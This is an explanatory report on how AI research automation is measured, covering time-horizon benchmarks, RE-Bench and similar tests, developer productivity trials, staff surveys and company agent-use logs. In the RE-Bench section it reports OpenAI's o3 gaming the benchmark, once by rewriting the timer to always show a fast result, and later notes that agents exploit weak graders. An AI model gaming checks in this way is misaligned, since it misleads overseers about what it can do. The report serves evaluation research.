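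In some fields a time horizon isn't meaningful, because tasks that take people longer aren't much harder for AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR did not consider meaningful. The price of a freelance coding job doesn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it either, although price should reflect the hours involved. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time people need for a task is a poor predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

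The growth of time horizons is more consistent across fields than their length. METR found exponential or faster growth in every field it could measure, and no field where progress was clearly slowing. Other methods give similar results on benchmark-style tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each task from which models solve it, then converts that difficulty to human time. It finds a doubling time of about six months without timing people on the tasks used for the forecast. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. Using a different formula for how success declines with task length ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper concluded that such horizons are useful summaries of performance on one benchmark, not universal properties of a model.

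All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, mostly in fields where AI was already fairly good. METR pointed out that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also had too little data on fields with short horizons to know whether those fields would catch up or stall.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of generality because it uses real paid freelance projects and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced it, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

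That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, on projects that METR didn't choose and that clients had paid for. It is the best evidence that the gains on METR's tasks reflect a broader improvement. It also addresses the worry about automatic scoring, because a project counts only if the result compares well with a professional's. But the best agent still fell short on most of the projects. Freelance work also suits an outsider who gets a brief and delivers a product, so the index can't show whether an agent could replace an employee who knows the organisation. The index doesn't use hours either, so its scores can't be converted into a time horizon.

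### Trend, level and generality

People draw three different claims from METR's chart, and they aren't equally well supported.

Newer models pass longer tasks than older ones, and the long-run doubling trend holds when researchers fit a different curve, allow for large errors in the human times, or replace METR's tasks with other benchmarks. The exact speed since 2024 is less certain, because it depends on a few long tasks whose human times are mostly estimates. For planning, it makes little difference whether the time horizon doubles every four months or every five. It would grow about eightfold in a year at the first rate and fivefold at the second, and most legislation would be too slow to keep up with either.

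A horizon of 40 hours means that an agent would pass an automatic test about half the time on self-contained technical tasks that would take a skilled newcomer a week. A company that gave the agent a week of its own engineers' work couldn't necessarily expect something usable. This difference matters for safety arguments that depend on the horizon being below some limit, such as METR's 2025 judgement that a 20-hour horizon was too short for rogue replication. Most of the known problems, such as the slow newcomers and the code that passes tests but fails review, make agents look more capable than they are, so these arguments have more margin for error than they appear to. Leaving out failed human attempts makes agents look less capable, but by a smaller amount.

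The claim that the ability is general has the weakest support. Growth has been similar in many fields, and the jump on the Remote Labor Index is hard to explain if agents are only learning to pass coding tests. But horizons have differed between fields by a factor of up to 100, and some fields have no sensible horizon to measure. For long projects, even what a time horizon means becomes unclear. In his note for METR, Kwa asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project with no feedback. He thought there was no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which an agent and a person work together over several exchanges.

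## Research tasks scored against human experts

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so errors in those times become errors in the result. Some tests instead compare the scores of agents and human specialists. Evaluators give both groups the same machine-learning problem, computers and amount of time, then score each solution, with credit for partial progress. They can also score the work at several points to see who is still improving.

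### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, has seven problems that resemble pieces of an AI company's engineering work.

| Problem | The job |
|---|---|
| Training script | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does |
| GPU kernel | Write fast low-level code for a running-total calculation on a graphics processor |
| Damaged model | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled |
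| Scaling laws | Predict the best settings for a training run from much smaller runs |
| Restricted design | Build a language model without using division or exponentiation |
| Chatbot | Turn the small version of GPT-2 into a useful chatbot |
| Rust contests | Write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust |

Each problem has its own unit, such as seconds or percent correct, so METR converts the results to a common scale. The working but mediocre solution that everyone starts from scores 0, and a strong reference solution by the problem's author scores 1:

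score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

If the starting code solves 10% of the test questions and the reference solves 50%, an entry that solves 30% scores 0.5. An entry can score above 1 by beating the reference.

Sixty-one people with strong machine-learning backgrounds made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About 82% of the attempts improved on the starting solution and 24% beat the reference solution, so the problems were hard but possible in eight hours. METR ran agents built on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview on the same problems. An eight-hour agent run cost about $123 in tokens, while METR paid people an average of about $1,855 per attempt.

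Given two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. Given eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and given 32 hours, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is over a low human score, because most people are still reading the code and setting up their first experiments at that point. METR calculated the 32-hour human score by taking the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and it combined agent runs in a similar way. One person with four days could have built on the first day's work, so people's twofold lead at 32 hours probably understates what they can do with more time.

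The crossover mattered because, on a two-hour test alone, agents would have seemed to be better AI researchers than people already. Real projects take weeks or months, and the agents' scores rose more slowly over longer periods. METR found that the agents knew a great deal and worked fast, but often fell back on generic solutions and struggled to build on their own results. As agents improved, people should have taken longer to overtake them, so evaluators could track how long that took.

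Later models improved a lot. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, gives a human-normalised RE-Bench average of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of the training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. If Google used METR's original scale, an average of 1.27 is higher than the scores of at least three quarters of the human attempts. The people had only eight hours, so the comparison cannot show whether they would outperform the model over a month.

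High scores on these problems also need to be checked for cheating. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs but under 1% of its runs on HCAST, the main source of METR's time-horizon tasks. On the training-script problem, o3 cheated in all 21 runs, once by rewriting the timer so that it always showed a fast result. METR thought the rates differed because agents on RE-Bench can read the whole scoring program.

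### Replicating papers and winning competitions

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into small requirements, 8,316 in all, and a language model marks which ones the agent has met.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI research agents, reports that the best agent in early 2025 scored 21% on PaperBench. On a subset of the papers that people also attempted, the best agent scored 27% and machine-learning doctoral students scored 41%. The students had 48 hours, and OpenAI counted the best of three attempts. The agent led for about the first day before the students overtook it, the same pattern as on RE-Bench. The survey lists PaperBench among tests that researchers ran once, on models from 2024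 and 2025, so the human lead is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

MLE-bench compares AI agents with the people who entered past contests, instead of recruiting people for the comparison. It contains 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent builds a model, and the benchmark compares its score with the original leaderboard. In the largest competitions, a bronze medal means finishing in the top 10%.

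When OpenAI introduced MLE-bench in October 2024, the best agent it tested won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the benchmark's competitions. ML-Master 2.0, an agent for long machine-learning projects, won medals in 56%, its developers reported in January 2026.

A medal on MLE-bench is easier to explain than a normalised score, but the comparison with people is looser. The human competitors often had months, whereas agents usually get 24 hours. But the competitions are old, so an agent may have read discussions of the winning solutions and can use methods that did not exist at the time. Scores from different systems are also hard to compare. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which tested an agent on all 75 competitions, compared systems by hours rather than computing power because their hardware varied. *MLExpert* (2026) used a smaller set of 22 competitions and reported both medals and the share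 of tasks on which a model beat the median human, which is a much lower standard than winning a medal.

### How the developers' own tests ran out

AI companies also write private tests based on their own work. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and has to make the code run faster. Anthropic set the pass mark at a fourfold speed-up, which it estimated would take a skilled person four to eight hours.

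| Model | Release | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

These figures don't mean that Mythos Preview was 17 times better at research than Opus 4. The code was small and self-contained, and a few standard changes can often make a slow program much faster. When models couldn't do a day of optimisation, they certainly couldn't replace a researcher, but now that they can, the test doesn't show whether they could replace one.

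When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it wrote that the model had saturated most of its automated research tests, so they no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached the next capability threshold. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that Anthropic asked its own researchers whether Claude had reached it, and they said no.

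To make a harder test, OpenAI built OpenAI-Proof Q&A from 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. Tests like this are closer to the real job, but a company has a limited supply of such problems. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that harder tests will always be possible but will keep getting more expensive. GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Recruiting people to set a human score on much longer tasks costs more.

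METR, an outside tester, had the same problem. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find the limit. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it misjudged which measures of success and which information mattered most. METR also relied on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

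By September, information from Anthropic had become the main evidence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It supplemented these with its own tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible.

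For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) expanded its assessment beyond what the model could do in a test. It also asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Test scores can't show whether that acceleration had already happened.

The conclusions of the third assessment, published in November, depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mostly on its speedrun performance and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

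This approach is reasonable when tests stop working, since a company's staff see a model fail at real work every day. It is also less independent, because Anthropic chose what to share and, for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR took no payment for the assessments. Outsiders can't repeat the interviews the way they could rerun a benchmark.

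### Finding something new

Most of the tests above reward an agent for improving a known kind of solution. Several newer tests measure whether it can come up with a new kind, and agents do much worse on these.

InnovationEval is the most direct of these. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its design for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They chose a recent paper that none of the tested models had seen. It introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a better way to train models in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had to find their own improvement, and Owen and Bye measured how much of the human method's gain they achieved. The best attempt achieved 15% of that gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye concluded that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

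A result from one paper is limited evidence, because a successful paper comes from researchers who found something that worked, and many other human researchers given the same starting point would also have found nothing. But the result is consistent with other findings from 2026.

- *ResearchGym* (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-5 to beat strong human results on research problems, with 12 hours and a $10 budget for using the model. It succeeded in one of 15 runs. The budget was tiny, which probably accounts for some of the failures.
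- *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave four agents eight powerful graphics processors and 12 hours on each of 25 scientific prediction problems. They mostly drew on the same toolbox of standard engineering techniques and rarely tried anything specific to the problem.
- *1GC-7RC* (2026) set agents seven research tasks on a single graphics card. They reliably built working training code, but on five tasks the winner owed its lead to one non-obvious trick that no other agent found.

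Each trick in the last result came from a different agent, so agents sometimes have good ideas, but not reliably. A company could benefit by running many agents and keeping the best result, as long as it could recognise which was best.

Recognising good ideas is hard for people too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which judges found a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. The survey also reports a six-day study with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent got the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers, plus a computing budget but no scientific help. It did substantial engineering work, but neither of its papers made substantive progress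 on the open problem, and experts rejected both.

### METR's tests of judgment

The judgment tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues require decisions whose correctness cannot be checked quickly. METR chose tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR designs evaluations itself, so its staff are well placed to recognise a good design, but they may also prefer designs that resemble their own.

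Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also says METR graded newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. These reports can both be true, since a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that a METR researcher would want to use. The grades are the safer guide to the result because they are METR's own wording. By those grades, the best models are at about the minimum standard after a large improvement in one year.

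In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Researchers need this skill to judge whether a project's reasoning is sound before spending months on it. METR had run a similar test on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, with a collection of already rated conceptual arguments.

These tests are small and their grading is subjective. Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan argues that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

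### Why fast feedback comes first

Agents have improved much faster at work that gives quick, clear feedback than at work that doesn't. A programmer who speeds up a piece of code can time it a minute later. Someone who chooses a research direction may wait a year to find out whether it was a good choice, and even then the outcome could have other explanations.

Part of the reason is the number of attempts an agent can make. Suppose a change to a program has a 2% chance of helping. If each test takes ten minutes, an agent can try 48 changes in eight hours, and the chance that at least one helps is 62%. If a test takes all eight hours, it can try only one, and the chance is 2%. The agent also needs a score for each change, because otherwise it can only guess which of the 48 worked.

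Training works the same way on a larger scale. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a good score, so developers can use it most easily where software can do the scoring. Coding and mathematics suit automatic scoring, and the capability gains that Epoch AI found to be accelerating are concentrated in those two fields. Developers can also produce training material in bulk. *MLExpert*, for example, trained its model partly on records of a stronger model working through Kaggle-style tasks, leaving out any that overlapped with MLE-bench.

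METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same division inside AI companies. Agents there finish long projects such as rewriting existing software, searching for security flaws and making programs faster, but they remain weak at strategic judgment.

Fast feedback may not fully explain the gap, because work that is easy to check also tends to have many examples online. *1GC-7RC* found agents stronger on common tasks, such as classifying text and images, than on rarer ones, such as learning from graphs, although all seven tasks had automatic scores, so familiarity matters too. Better training data could close the gap fairly quickly if familiarity explains most of it, but if the lack of a quick score does, developers would need another way to tell good judgment from bad during training.

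The gap could also close if companies replace a slow test with a quick approximation, such as a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one, or use another model as the grader. Both methods work only as well as the substitute, and agents can exploit a weak one, as o3 did when it rewrote the timer. The improvement on METR's design task also suggests that skills from easily checked work carry over to some extent.

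OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about why. Agents may lack judgment, or employees' requests may leave out background that a test would include.

The argument about runaway acceleration depends heavily on how much of AI research is slow-feedback work, because the parts that agents can't do limit the speed of the whole. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Software can score a thousand runs overnight, but a METR researcher has to read every proposed evaluation, so evidence that agents' judgment is improving will arrive more slowly than evidence about their coding ability.

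## Randomized trials and surveys of how much AI speeds people up

An agent's benchmark score doesn't measure whether it saves people time. In a benchmark the agent works alone, but in ordinary use a person usually works with it and has to explain the task, wait, read the result and fix it. An agent that fails a test because it left out the documentation may still save an engineer an afternoon, while another may pass with code that takes longer to check than to write. Randomized trials measure the time saved directly by having people do real tasks, randomly choosing which ones they may use AI for, and comparing the times.

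### METR's 2025 trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found gains. In one, developers with AI were 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and AI training data probably contains many of those. Studies in real workplaces found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). These counts can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code and people may split one change into several. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by timing real tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI.

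The 16 developers had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, and reported how long each took, including any fixes made after another developer reviewed the code.

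Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The table shows how long different groups expected a task to take with AI if it takes 100 minutes without it.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
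| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were fairly good at predicting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, and many hours of using it hardly changed their minds. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but the trial was too small to separate them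 reliably.

Sixteen people on mature projects with strict standards can't represent programmers in general. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though those who had were slowed by a similar amount. The models are long out of date. The trial is now mainly useful as a check on self-reports, because it is the only study METR knows of that has both estimates and measurements of the same quantity for the same people.

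### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the raw results alone don't establish that AI helped.

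METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI speeds up most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more to decline. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

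Suppose AI shortens six of a developer's ten equally long tasks by 5% and the other four by 80%. All ten then take 35% less time, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures a reduction of only 5%. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound because of this kind of selection. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

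The timing had become unreliable because developers often started an agent on one task and did something unrelated while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours to count toward each. There could also be an error in the opposite direction. People who have relied on agents for a year may have become slower by hand, which would make AI look more helpful than it would to a programmer who had never stopped practising. The trial can't separate this effect from a real gain.

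METR still concluded that recent models materially speed developers up. That is probably right, but the conclusion relies partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence the first trial had shown to be unreliable.

The design gets harder to sustain as AI improves, because developers have to give up more to work without it. METR considered shorter, better-paid experiments, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, though the latter would put off even more people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which every participant had AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and all had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight,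 a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This figure is the gain from one model to another, so it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with using no AI. The task also has a result that is easy to time, which is the kind of task agents do best. The gain on messier research could be much smaller.

### Speed and value

People change what they work on when they have AI, so there is more than one correct answer to how much faster it makes them. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take one hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each. When AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the engineer still splits the day equally, and so finishes four code changes a day instead of 0.8, along with the same four documents.

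With AI, the old day's work would take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a 1.67-fold speed-up. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a threefold speed-up. The gain in value lies between these two figures. For example, if value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, it rises 2.24-fold. The three figures fall in this order when people know where AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly, but the order can reverse if they misjudge where it helps.

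People get the threefold figure when they estimate how long their week's work would have taken by hand. The gap is widest when AI makes a long job very quick, because people then do things that would not have been worth doing by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". An example is an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build but matters little to the project.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. One question was about speed and three were about value, including how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answer was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on the question. On one of the value questions, respondents gave a median of 1.3-fold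 for March 2025 and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027.

The answers are fairly consistent with one another but may still be inaccurate. METR notes that the 1.3 figure for March 2025 roughly matches what the developers in its first trial believed, and those developers were slower with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier errors and corrected for them. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the work, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the change.

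The sample could also be unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI may also have strong views on it. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep AI tools. METR considers this figure weak evidence, partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the value.

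### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A third method uses the records that agents save of every session. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. A language model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful part of the work without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The time savings for the seven people ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

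Deng describes these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates she had for comparison, and were mostly too long. When she asked several colleagues how much time they had saved on particular days, all of them gave lower figures than those estimated from the transcripts. Some of the work also wouldn't have been done without AI. In one person's sample of eight code changes, this was true of the equivalent of 3.5, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.

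Transcripts also cover only the part of the day when people use the agent. Someone who works four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 20 hours of work done in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times. Epoch AI used similar AI estimates for people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and also treated the result as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

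The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others averaged between about 1.1 and 1.6. Deng suggests that METR's trials may therefore have underestimated AI's speedup by assigning tasks one at a time. But the extra tasks people run in parallel may be the least valuable ones, in which case part of the 13-fold figure comes from doing more minor tasks.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

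In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. They estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, so some of the gain came from extra tasks. Some said tasks took longer with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

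Anthropic cited METR's first trial as a reason for caution, but argued that its staff had learned which tasks to hand over to AI. It also pointed out that each engineer was merging 67% more pull requests a day, though that count can rise without more work getting done. The respondents were judging their employer's main product.

After Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's research tests, the company relied mainly on a much smaller survey of 16 staff to judge whether the model had reached the next capability threshold. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

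METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey on several grounds. One was that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%, though a 45% chance would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

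The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title named the threshold, and its opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input in ruling it in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher probability than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted those five, but not those whose answers implied low risk. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. People may also find it harder to give an alarming answer when talking to a colleague than when filling in a form.

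One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR said this wrongly counted a missing answer as a negative one. After the follow-ups, the other 15 participants put the chance below 50%. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

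### Which way each method errs

METR's estimates for late 2025 and early 2026 are easier to compare when expressed as multiples of a person's pace or output without AI. In the trial, for example, taking 18% less time means working 1.22 times as fast.

| Method | Estimate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up trial | 1.04 (new recruits) and 1.22 (returning developers) | Too low, because keen users and the best tasks for AI are missing |
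| Survey, value | 1.4 to 2 | Probably too high, because people misjudge what they would do without AI |
| Survey, speed | 3 | Too high, for the same reason and because it counts low-value extra tasks |
| Transcripts | 1.5 to 13 | Too high, because it covers only work done with AI, including low-value extras |

If the errors run in these directions, the typical technical worker in early 2026 probably got more done with AI than the trial's central estimates imply, but less than twice as much as they would have without it. This range is rough because the methods covered different people.

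Heavy users inside AI companies could be well above it. Kwa used the growth in code merged by Anthropic's researchers to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled their effective output by the second quarter of 2026. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. The first trial is a reason to doubt that, because developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work even though they took longer.

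Individual gains also don't fully carry over to a company's output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but code review became a bottleneck that kept some of the gains from reaching output.

Self-reports are therefore poor evidence of how large a speed-up is. They may be better evidence of whether it is growing, if researchers repeatedly ask the same people the same question and the bias stays roughly constant. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants. It also advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools.

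Staff who overstate their speed-up in these surveys make runaway acceleration look closer than it is, so a low figure from them is fairly reassuring. Answers to Anthropic's question about replacing a researcher probably erred the other way, because its wording and the selective follow-ups both favoured the reassuring answer. METR's later assessment of Anthropic depended less on what staff believed. It combined employee surveys with about 15 interviews and internal data on model performance, staffing and computing, according to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

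## Records of how AI companies use their own agents

AI companies' computers log what their agents do, so the companies don't have to rely on what their staff believe about agents. The logs cover real requests, including the vague and tedious ones that benchmarks tend to leave out. But outsiders can't inspect the logs, so the public sees only the totals that each company chooses to publish.

The most familiar figure is the share of code that AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report 75% or more. That share has little room to rise, and it doesn't show how often a person had to correct the agent or whether anyone read the code. In 2026 researchers proposed more informative records, and the companies began to publish some of them.

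### What companies could record

In a March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for research automation. Several concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by taking over routine tasks and leaving people more time for checking. The table lists some of the metrics and how much effort Chan and colleagues expect each to take.

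| Metric | What it could show | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Whether agents are replacing people | Low |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from wages to computing | Low |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether mistakes by AI are becoming more costly | Low |
| Lists of agents' permissions | What agents can do without asking | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people do the research or supervise it | Moderate |
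| Incidents of AI subverting the research | Whether agents work against their overseers | Moderate |
| Reviews of past defects | How many errors got past human and automated checks | High |

Each metric can mislead on its own. A company that buys more chips for larger training runs raises its capital share even if its agents do nothing new. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to read the metrics together. They would worry, for example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common. Companies may not want rivals to see the figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

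A company can't report how much of AI research it has automated without a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI published one in June 2026, modelled on O*NET, a long-established system for classifying jobs by their tasks. It contains more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At one level, the AI collaborates with a person. At a higher level, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

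Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt, and the ratings are its own judgements. The list can be used to track the fraction of research tasks that AI has taken over, but that fraction depends on how one weights the tasks, because the list includes both choosing a research programme and writing a status update.

### Agent use at OpenAI

The most detailed records come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

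An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so the ratio means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The total adds up the hours of agents that run at the same time, including those started by other agents. An agent that spends six hours on a failed approach adds as much as one that spends six hours on a discovery, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents do three-quarters of OpenAI's research.

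OpenAI also valued the agents' work at API prices, which outside customers pay for the same models. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the October figures were $2,400 at the median and $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

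The median thus quadrupled in about two months, which fits the estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson of Epoch AI. Earlier growth was almost as fast. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI-led study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the company's legal staff, the increase was 13-fold.

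An increase in use doesn't necessarily mean an increase in benefit. OpenAI lists several possible reasons for the growth in the dollar value of its agent use, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in the models' behaviour and scaffolds. The dollar figures are also based on list prices, which may be well above what it costs OpenAI to run the agents.

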